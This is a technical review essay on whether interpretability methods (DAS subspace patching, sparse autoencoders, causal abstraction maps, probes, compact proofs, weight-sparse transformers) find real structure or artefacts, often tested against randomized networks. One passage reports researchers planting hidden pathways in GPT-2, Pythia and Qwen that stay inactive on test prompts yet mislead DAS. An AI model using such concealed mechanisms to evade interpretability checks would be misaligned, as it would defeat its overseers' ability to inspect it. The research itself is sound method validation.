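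A training objective that rewards larger effects will therefore tend to find directions with exaggerated effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models from six families, with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. In the six smallest models, tested on movie reviews, DAS directions in the last state before the output had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the entire input. Training the directions to match the network's own effect instead of maximizing the effect removed most of the excess. DAS directions also had larger effects than patching the whole state at most locations in the middle of the network, including some where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

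This probably applies even to the direction in the running total that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. They trained it to maximize its effect, which may partly explain why it removed more of the preference (140.7 percent) than patching everything did (123.6 percent).

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, two sizes of Pythia, and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models answered as before. But when the team trained DAS on the altered models to switch a pronoun between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 percent of its successes depended mainly on a planted pathway, except with pathways designed to keep every neuron within its normal range. DAS relied on planted pathways less often on a grammar task in which the model's own signal was stronger. The share was at most 7 percent of successes in GPT-2 Small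 but reached 76 percent in Qwen.

Planted pathways show what DAS will do if a shortcut exists, but not how often shortcuts exist. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) had shown that common interventions push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes in ways that activate hidden pathways. Liu and Chen therefore checked unmodified models by forcing later neurons back into their normal ranges and seeing whether the answer stayed the same. At most 0.8 percent of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on abnormal activity. The exception came when they kept DAS from using the most obvious directions in Qwen. About 30 percent of its successes on the grammar task then looked suspicious, though they could not confirm that these successes were false.

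The low figure is only somewhat reassuring because the check caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted pathways that didn't push neurons out of range, compared with 80 to 94 percent of those that did. Liu and Chen also patched the running total, where Makelov and colleagues expect few illusions, rather than the inside of an MLP, where they expect many. So the result doesn't contradict the claim that misleading directions are common within MLPs.

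### How far the patching illusion should spread

Both studies cover several families of language model, all of them transformers. Liu and Chen also used a small two-layer classifier, but only to test ways of detecting pathways that they had planted in it. We therefore have to infer whether the illusion arises in other architectures without being planted, but the mathematics makes the inference fairly safe. The formula for the largest effect requires only a smooth network, a difference between two runs, and an output that responds to the activation. Mamba, RWKV and convolutional networks all meet these conditions, at least approximately, so directions that exaggerate should exist in all of them, and DAS should find those directions.

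The version of the illusion that relies on exactly disconnected directions has narrower requirements, because a layer has to widen its input and then shrink it again before adding the result to the residual stream. RWKV has such layers, and Mamba's standard layers double the width before shrinking it, so at least half of their inner dimensions are disconnected in the same sense. Trying DAS on either architecture would probably have reproduced the illusion and looked like a success for the method.

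Some architectures lack this feature. In the larger ResNets, each block narrows its input and widens it again at the end, so the final step doesn't have to discard anything. If the disconnected dimensions are the main cause, misleading directions should be weaker inside these blocks. They probably wouldn't disappear, because a direction that affects the output only slightly can play nearly the same role in the illusion as one that doesn't affect it at all. But a researcher would already have to understand the illusion to know to try a ResNet.

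Patching the whole layer takes one extra run on the same network. In GPT-2 Small, it gave −8 percent, while the trained direction gave 46.7 percent. Another precaution is to choose directions without looking at their effect on the output. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) divide the running total into parts so that, within each part, each activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbor. They use patching only afterwards, to test the parts. In GPT-2 Small, the effects of patching were concentrated in a few parts, with an average score of 0.71 on a scale where 0 means evenly spread, compared with 0.21 for a random division. The training never rewarded a large effect, so this concentration is harder to explain as a product of the search.

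## Methods that report structure in untrained networks

Some interpretability methods succeed on almost every network because they are flexible enough to fit anything, or because their usual test is too easy to pass. Trying another architecture will rarely expose either problem. A more direct check is to run the method on a network that has learned nothing, as Adebayo and colleagues did with saliency maps. Researchers have since done this with sparse autoencoders, probes and causal abstraction, and all three produced plausible findings.

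### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each ordinary trained model with four variants:

- The model at step 0, with the random weights it had before training began.
- A re-randomized model, in which random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the numbers in each trained weight matrix.
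- A re-randomized model that kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.
- A control, which was the trained model with noise in place of its input vectors. The noise was new each time a token occurred, so the word "dog" never had the same vector twice.

The re-randomized models are a fairer comparison than the model at step 0 because training changes the overall size of the weights, and size alone can affect how activations grow from layer to layer.

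SAEs usually have too many features for people to read, so a language model reads passages that activate each feature and writes a short explanation, such as "words about the weather". A language model then gets passages with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge in which passages the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The score is the AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

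In Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control stayed close to 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones, at least compared with the control. In the smallest models, random weights led to lower interpretability scores, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This fits Bricken and colleagues' 2023 finding that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. A researcher who checked the score only on a small model would not have known that it stopped distinguishing trained from random models at larger sizes.

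If trained and random networks get the same score, the score has a likelihood ratio of about 1 as evidence that the features came from training. Repeating the test on more networks with the same problem doesn't help, because the combined ratio is still about 1. Heap and colleagues tested only Pythia, so their results don't give a figure for Mamba or RWKV. But the likely causes don't involve attention, so a random Mamba model probably wouldn't behave very differently.

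### A measure that does separate them

Heap and colleagues expected the features themselves to differ, even where the scores didn't. They measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let pᵢ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token i, in the passages that activate it most. The token entropy is

H = −(sum over all tokens of pᵢ log pᵢ)

A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

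In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low because most features responded to one or a few tokens. Such features are very easy to explain, which probably accounts for much of the random models' high scores.

Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure abstraction. The control also had high entropy, although its inputs were noise. A feature with both high entropy and a good explanation is therefore more impressive than a feature with just one of these.

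This result also gives more reason to doubt the closest feature matches between Pythia and Mamba, because most of them were features for single tokens, and random transformers have many of those.

### Random networks compute something too

One could reply that the SAEs were right about the random networks. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = Dz + noise

where z is a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero, and D squeezes it into fewer dimensions. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

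Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same. An SAE that recovers z from the output has correctly described something in the activations, even though the layer has learned nothing.

Real layers also contain nonlinear functions, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data with sparse features through a small untrained network. SAEs could still compress the outputs well, and did nearly as well even when the inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features. A random network may therefore preserve sparse structure from its input, create the appearance of it, or both. Heap and colleagues left open which effect matters more in random transformers.

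They accept that an SAE might faithfully describe this simple kind of computation. That computation isn't real structure in the sense used here. A layer of a random network can have a direction for Tuesday even though the network hasn't learned a concept of Tuesday.

SAEs face a harder test when the input doesn't already contain the concepts in such a convenient form. Karvonen and colleagues ran one in 2024 with transformers trained on chess games, and SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from the trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess and text give different results because the data differ. A rare word such as "serendipitous" gives the activations a sparse structure from the start, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare. The chess result is good evidence that SAEs can find learned structure because the study included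 a random baseline on a suitable task.

### Freezing the autoencoder instead of the network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models as they were and randomized part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three handicapped versions:

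- With a frozen encoder, random numbers fix the pattern that each feature responds to. Training can adjust only the threshold for responding and the decoder.
- With a frozen decoder, every feature keeps a random direction.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above. This allows it to turn by up to 37 degrees.

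The experiments used two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 features. Besides reconstruction and interpretability, they tested probing and editing. The probing test picks the feature that best separates two kinds of example, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones. In the editing test, changing the features for "Paris" should change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan but leave the language as French.

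The best frozen versions came close to the fully trained SAE in Gemma's layer 12, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These headline figures take the best baseline for each test, however, and no single frozen SAE matched the trained one on everything:

| SAE on Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
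|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing score is the average of two rates: how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and 1 on the second, averaging 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore close to the score for no editing, and the tie at the top of the table depends on the soft-frozen decoder. In Llama and in Gemma's layer 19, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the near ties there are weak evidence about whether training matters.

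The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of about √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with almost any feature that training favors, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any direction in the dictionary reaching 0.8 with an arbitrary feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but a cosine of 0.6 may be plenty for editing. Their stricter version is better evidence, because its limit of 0.95 leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31, and the SAE still scored 0.68 on editing and 0.64 on probing.

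Over three runs of each SAE, the fully trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs, the other comparisons could easily have missed a real difference. But the advantage was often small. Someone who saw only the trained SAE's probing score of 0.72 would probably not have guessed that random directions could reach 0.69.

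The frozen SAE scores well partly because its dictionary is so large that some of its 73,728 random features will happen to line up with the difference between positive and negative reviews. But that difference has to be present in Gemma's activations, and Gemma is a trained model, so a frozen SAE can still detect something the network learned. The experiment shows that a good score doesn't establish that the SAE found the network's own features, though it leaves open whether there were such features to find.

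### Recovering features that are known in advance

To check the features directly, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They made the task easier for the SAEs, for instance by giving them a dictionary of exactly 3,200 features and the correct number of active ones. In the more realistic version, some features were active thousands of times more often than others.

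All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance in that version, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka each recovered only 7 to 9 percent.

Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most common ones. This helps explain the high score. The most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of the activity in this data, so an SAE can do well on reconstruction by learning those features and approximating the rest.

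When features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, although it explained about 67 percent of the variance. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a 2026 benchmark whose artificial features are correlated, as real ones presumably are. Its best matches with the true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 or 0.83, depending on how many features could be active, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the other designs.

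These results partly support SAEs, since at least one design can find the right features under favorable conditions. But on Gemma, the frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one, so TopK's success on artificial data may not carry over. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training the three frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test.

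Another possible defense is that SAE features work in groups, so it is unfair to test them one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues tried probing with the five best features instead of one, and the trained SAEs still beat the best frozen ones by only 3 to 8 percentage points. They also point out that this defense would undermine the usual way of using SAEs, in which researchers label individual features and steer with them.

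### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction has a more demanding test than SAEs do, because the network has to respond to interventions as the proposed algorithm predicts. Its weakness is that the mapping between the network and the algorithm is flexible.

That step uses an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation h in new coordinates. Some of the coordinates stand for a variable in the algorithm. To intervene on the variable, a researcher

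1. computes φ(h) for two inputs,
2. copies the variable's coordinates from the second input into the first,
3. applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an ordinary activation, and lets the network finish.

The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. DAS, the technique behind the subspace patching illusion, normally uses a rotation for φ, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation, or even linear.

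Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm under five assumptions:

1. One could in principle list all the possible inputs, as with texts or digital images.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activation.
3. In every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
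4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues showed that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if we ignore rounding.

Roughly, the map can act as a lookup table. Suppose a swap takes the variable's coordinates from sentence B and everything else from sentence A. Because the layer has lost no information, the two parts are enough to identify both sentences. The map φ⁻¹ can then return an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer for that pair, which exists by the third assumption. If A and B are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, so the network has to give the right answer by itself. In every other case the map can supply an activation that produces the right answer, so the network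 never needs to compute the variable.

They also trained maps on real networks, because a proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it. One experiment used the task in which John and Mary go to a store and the model has to say who receives the milk. The proposed algorithm has one variable, recording whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, the algorithm reached 100 percent accuracy in randomly initialized Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

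Random models can't do this task, so they violate the fifth assumption, and the experiment goes beyond what the theorem covers. By the usual standard, a researcher would have concluded that all these models implement the same algorithm, even though they had learned nothing. The trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, which also fail the task, scored lower than their random counterparts.

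The learned maps did not always work. In a separate task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, one of the proposed algorithms stayed at about 50 percent with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough. In the task with names, the map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that were not in its training data. That check would have exposed the problem on a single architecture, while trying more models would not have.

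### Why linear maps mostly avoid the problem

A linear map applies the same matrix to every activation, so it can't keep a separate entry for each pair of sentences, and the lookup-table argument doesn't apply to it. In the experiments, the accuracy of linear maps also tracked the models' performance. Pythia-410M began to learn the task with names after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's accuracy rose along with the model's and approached 100 percent only at the end of training, whereas the most complex nonlinear map was close to 100 percent throughout.

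This makes linear maps look like the better choice, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that intuition formally. Networks can store information nonlinearly, and a linear map will miss it if they do. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so the maps may compute a small part of the solution themselves.

A linear map might miss more in some architectures than in others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly. But it describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, with "onion" representations that are clearly nonlinear. A method restricted to linear maps might fail on those networks while an unrestricted one succeeded. The restricted method's successes would then be stronger evidence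 of real structure, even though the method would be less general.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. Its main example is a rule that doesn't exist in English, in which a singular verb follows a man and a plural verb follows a woman, as in "the woman next to the counter are".

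A simplified model with two numbers shows how a map can find this rule anyway. Let a be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Let b control the verb, so that the model writes "is" when b is below −1 and "are" when it is above 1. The subjects are all singular, so b is −2 in every sentence. Now choose the map

z = a, w = b − 2a

A sentence about a man has (z, w) = (−1, 0), and one about a woman has (1, −4). Copying z from the woman's sentence into the man's gives (1, 0), which the map turns back into a = 1 and b = 2, so the model writes "are". The model never used a to choose the verb, so the connection between a and the verb comes from the map.

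Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this false rule in Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and also in other models. Nobody would believe the rule, so it does no harm, but its appearance in several models shows that a false finding can transfer between them. They also proved that rotations can produce such features under stricter conditions.

Their other example is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers, it might have a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map seemed to succeed. Yet when they deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, about as much as when they deleted random dimensions. Models can sometimes compensate for damage, so this isn't conclusive, but it is strong evidence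 that the model hardly uses those dimensions to add. By contrast, for genuine subject-verb agreement, the direction that separated the inputs could also be used to steer the output.

### Dead salmon and random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in emotional social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the situations. The analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

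*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem. In the paper's simplest example, the team fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with random weights. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted whether it was positive better than chance.

Méloux and colleagues concede that a standard correction for multiple tests removes the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss, because a random network still gives different words different vectors, and words like "awful" help predict a review's sentiment. The probe may therefore be picking up a real pattern in the text, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

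They think the deeper problem is identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the available observations fit it and no other. To state this precisely, they define an interpretability task by three choices: the questions that an explanation must answer about the network, the explanations that are allowed, and a measure of error. For an explanation e,

L(e) = average over the questions of the error between the network's answer and e's answer

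The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest L, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several explanations tie, a method should return all of them instead of an arbitrary one.

These methods can fail in two ways, which call for different remedies. Probes and SAEs mostly suffer from underspecification, where many models fit the same data. Restricting the allowed explanations helps with this, as the linear maps did. Causal methods mostly suffer from overdetermination, where several parts of the network could each produce the behavior alone. Suppose a network copies a positive number x into two neurons and outputs the larger of them. A circuit containing either neuron alone reproduces the output perfectly. The two circuits are equally simple, so preferring the simplest one doesn't help a researcher choose between them. The researcher would need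 more varied interventions, such as setting one neuron to a much larger number, to discover that the output depends on both.

Testing the method on more architectures doesn't solve this. If two circuits fit equally well in every network, a method with a fixed tie-breaking rule might return the first every time, and its findings would agree because of the rule. A method that breaks ties at random would give conflicting findings even if the networks were identical. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even a perfect match under intervention doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

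Some researchers think that a network implements one true algorithm and that interpretability should look for it. Méloux and colleagues reply that their argument is compatible with this view, because anyone looking for the true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates.

### Testing against randomized networks

As a first safeguard, they propose a statistical test that applies the same method to many randomized copies of the network. If there are B copies, the p-value is

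p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. At the usual threshold, one random copy that does as well as the trained network is enough to fail the test.

They tried this on probes for sentiment in BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 20 random copies. The advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, so a test with more copies or more data might have detected a difference. On a simpler task, identifying parts of speech, the middle layers passed and the others didn't. The test therefore doesn't reject everything, which makes the successes more convincing.

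A third experiment, on Pythia-160M, tested whether a probe could read the latitude and longitude of a place from its name. This time the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings already contained some geographical information, but the trained model's final layers clearly beat the random copies. If the copies had been random throughout, a good result could have come from the trained embeddings alone and would not have shown that the later layers added anything.

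To test other claims, researchers can randomize a single block to see whether that block matters, rotate the activations at random to see whether individual neurons are special, or use a partly trained model to find out when a structure appeared. Several of these comparisons need no retraining and little computation. But Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks a "low bar" because beating it doesn't make an explanation identifiable. In the network with two copies of x, either circuit could easily beat every random copy, and the test would give no reason to prefer one circuit over the other.

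## What detailed work on one architecture can establish

If researchers work on one architecture and know exactly how its parts combine, they can use a stricter test than beating random copies of the network. They can calculate what the network must do if their explanation is right, sometimes including particular inputs it should get wrong, and check whether it does. A method that has to run on every architecture can't use most of this knowledge, because it can rely only on what all networks have, such as activations and outputs.

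### Reading an attention head from its weights

The best-known example is the account of attention in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. An attention head in such a network uses separate weights for two jobs. The query and key weights, W_Q and W_K, determine how much the current token draws on each earlier one. The value and output weights, W_V and W_O, determine how drawing on a token changes the prediction.

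In a one-layer network, if we ignore the order of the tokens, the two jobs come down to two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

QK (attention) = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

OV (effect) = W_U W_O W_V W_E

Here W_E turns tokens into vectors and W_U turns vectors into scores for the next token. What a head adds to a word's score is its attention to an earlier token multiplied by the effect of that token. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". In this invented example, it gives "keep" 0.5 of its attention when the current word is "in" and 0.4 when it is "at". Drawing on "keep" raises the score for "mind" by 3 and the score for "bay" by 2:

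| Text so far | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| keep … in | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| keep … at | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The head can't make the two correct phrases more likely without also making "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. The algebra guarantees this error within a single head, but other parts of the network could cancel it, so an experiment is needed to show whether it affects the final prediction. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors like this when they read the tables of real one-layer models, but they did not measure how much the errors worsened the models' predictions.

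The tables come from the weights alone, so their patterns can't result from a researcher's choice of text. They can also be compared with tables from random weights. Many heads seemed to copy, meaning that drawing on a token raised that token's score. The OV table of a copying head should have mostly positive eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions), while random weights give about as many negative ones as positive. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. Elhage and colleagues regard this as strong evidence but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

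The method works only in a narrow range of networks. It doesn't cover MLPs, and it requires every layer to read from and add to the running total linearly, a property Elhage and colleagues call very unusual among architectures. Even within that range, a single OV table has about 2.5 billion entries, so a researcher can look up any entry but can't understand the whole table at once.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

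A prediction about two phrases tests very little of what a network does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the same decomposition to prove how well a network performs over all possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks were right 99.92 percent of the time on average.

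They studied one of these networks and found that it attends much more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. The other 150 worked the same way. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. With the input 60, 60, 60, 63, the largest number gets about 93 percent of the attention, but with a near-tie like 62, 62, 62, 63 it gets only about 53 percent, which leaves little room for error.

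One can prove the accuracy of such a network without understanding it by running all 16.8 million inputs. An explanation allows a shorter proof. For example, the network's output is a weighted mix of what it copies, so it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Wherever the explanation is silent, the proof assumes the worst. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of doing this, including these four:

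| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| Check sequences of up to three numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The refinement in the third row shows how understanding a network can improve a proof about it. Suppose one part of the network adds 0 to the correct answer's score for even numbers and 10 for odd ones, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0, because it combines two cases that never occur together. A researcher who knows that both parts depend on the same number can add their contributions before taking the worst case, which gives 10. In the real networks, a refinement of this kind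 doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

This is a severe test in Mayo's sense, because a wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, only a weak one. An untrained network rarely outputs the largest number, so no valid proof could give it a high guarantee. The accuracy figure means little unless we also know how much computation the proof takes, since running the model on every input gives a perfect bound and no insight. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats such proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity together.

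Gross and colleagues also found that explanations closer to the truth gave better guarantees. Some of their proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number being attended to. Networks that fit this assumption more closely tended to get higher guarantees, even among proofs of the same length. In the clearest case, the fit accounted for 41 percent of the variation in guarantees between networks.

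The method has trouble with larger networks because worst cases multiply. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to build proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reconstructs many layers from one set of features. The guaranteed error grows from layer to layer as

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the guarantee after 12 layers allows an error of about 41, even if the real errors mostly cancel. The paper obtains useful bounds for single MLP layers but none for a whole language model. It does report progress on a smaller problem, the group operations that Chughtai and colleagues studied, where later work found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

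Verification software can provide more limited guarantees for existing networks. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used it to bound how far GPT-2's SAEs can depart from the activations they reconstruct when synonyms replace words in the input. They did the same for its transcoders, which imitate an MLP using sparse features. The bound on the error was larger in later layers, but so was the largest error they found by searching for bad inputs, so loose bounds don't explain the increase. Retraining one SAE with the verifier in mind cut the bound by about 90 percent. The software can't yet handle a whole language model, so they checked each layer separately.

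Proving that a circuit matches the full network does not solve the identifiability problem. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) find circuits in image networks that provably match the full network over whole regions of inputs. They illustrate the problem with a small logical network that takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute b, a, a, a⊕b, a⊕b and 0, where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Combining all six with ⊕ gives b. The first part alone also gives b, and so do the second and fourth together, since a ⊕ (a ⊕ b) = b. Both circuits match the network on every input, and removing any part from either would break the match. Someone who prefers smaller circuits would choose the first part alone, but the proof does not show that the network relies on it more than on the other circuit.

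### Networks made simple enough to read

Another approach is to train a network so that its mechanism is easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing performance. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted the code equally well.

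One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One indicates that there is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Performance on the task stayed intact when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average value, but removing the circuit ruined it.

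A second circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, led to a more surprising prediction. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it outputs two closing brackets when the average is above 0.15. After 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.2 and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the circuit closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list has an average of only 0.05, so the circuit should mistakenly close it with one bracket.

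Gao and colleagues tested longer lists, and the complete model made the mistake they had predicted from the circuit. This is very good evidence for their explanation of the sparse model, because the prediction came before the test. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake, but this is weaker evidence about them, since a network could have trouble with long lists for many reasons.

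*weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits differ from the sparse models' "true computations". The experiment with long lists partly answers this objection for one circuit, because the unpruned model failed in the way the pruned circuit implied. The other circuits need similar tests.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tried to explain individual weights. It succeeded for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers but for far fewer in ordinary ones, including Pythia-70m. I would be more suspicious of the procedure if it had succeeded everywhere, because researchers have good reason to think that most single weights in ordinary networks take part in many unrelated computations. I therefore don't count theGAP against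 the procedure, though a supporter of general methods might.

Sparse training makes a mechanism simpler, but researchers still have to discover it. If they build the mechanism themselves, they can check a method's answer directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* runs this kind of check on cross-layer transcoders, which several groups use to trace circuits in language models. The transcoder represented a small logical network's multi-step computation as a sum of one-step computations. This matched the network's behavior, so a behavioral test would have missed the mistake on this or any other architecture.

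### An explanation that fits one network

Even a complete description of one network may provide little information about another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, May 2026) describes a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets. Before the analysis, McCann set four numerical standards for how closely the description had to match the network's outputs, its weights, the effects of patching each part and the damage from removing each part.

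McCann acknowledges that three of the four standards turned out to be impossible to fail, so setting their thresholds in advance, though good practice, gave no protection. The description was the trained network itself, tidied up and labelled, so its weights had to match, and the formula for predicting the effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. The error on the fourth standard was 1.74 times the limit.

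The tests became informative when McCann applied the description of the original network to four more with the same design, task, and input and output weights. Three of them produced nearly the same outputs as the original. But the predicted effects of removing each part of a network correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, well short of the required 0.99.

McCann attributes much of the difference to rotation. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that rotating the axes of a transformer's running total, along with every matrix that uses it, doesn't change what the model does. Two training runs may therefore store the same information along different axes. When McCann applied one network's SAE to another network's activations, the SAE did worse than predicting the average. After McCann rotated the activations once, it explained nearly as much variance as it had on its own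 network. Nine training runs of Pythia-70m gave a similar result, with 85 to 99 percent of the variance explained after rotation.

These figures overstate how much the networks share. In the small network, the SAE also explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with the same average and spread as the activations, so aligning the overall spread of two networks' activations might be enough for a good score. A stricter test is whether the same features activate on the same tokens. On that test, the average correlation in Pythia rose only to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation.

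Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with rotation. SAEs trained separately on different Pythia runs had directions that matched with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, without any rotation applied to align them. If the runs differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, even the best match among about 4,000 features should be only around 0.2. Perhaps the SAEs all started from the same random directions and stayed close to them. If so, the match is an artifact of the method and would appear in any architecture. Training the SAEs from different starting points would test this.

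### The price of detail

The networks in these studies are tiny by current standards, and the work doesn't scale easily. Gao and colleagues chose the circuits that looked simplest to interpret by hand, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They have struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models because they are so inefficient to train and run. They are also training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer, but the results are preliminary.

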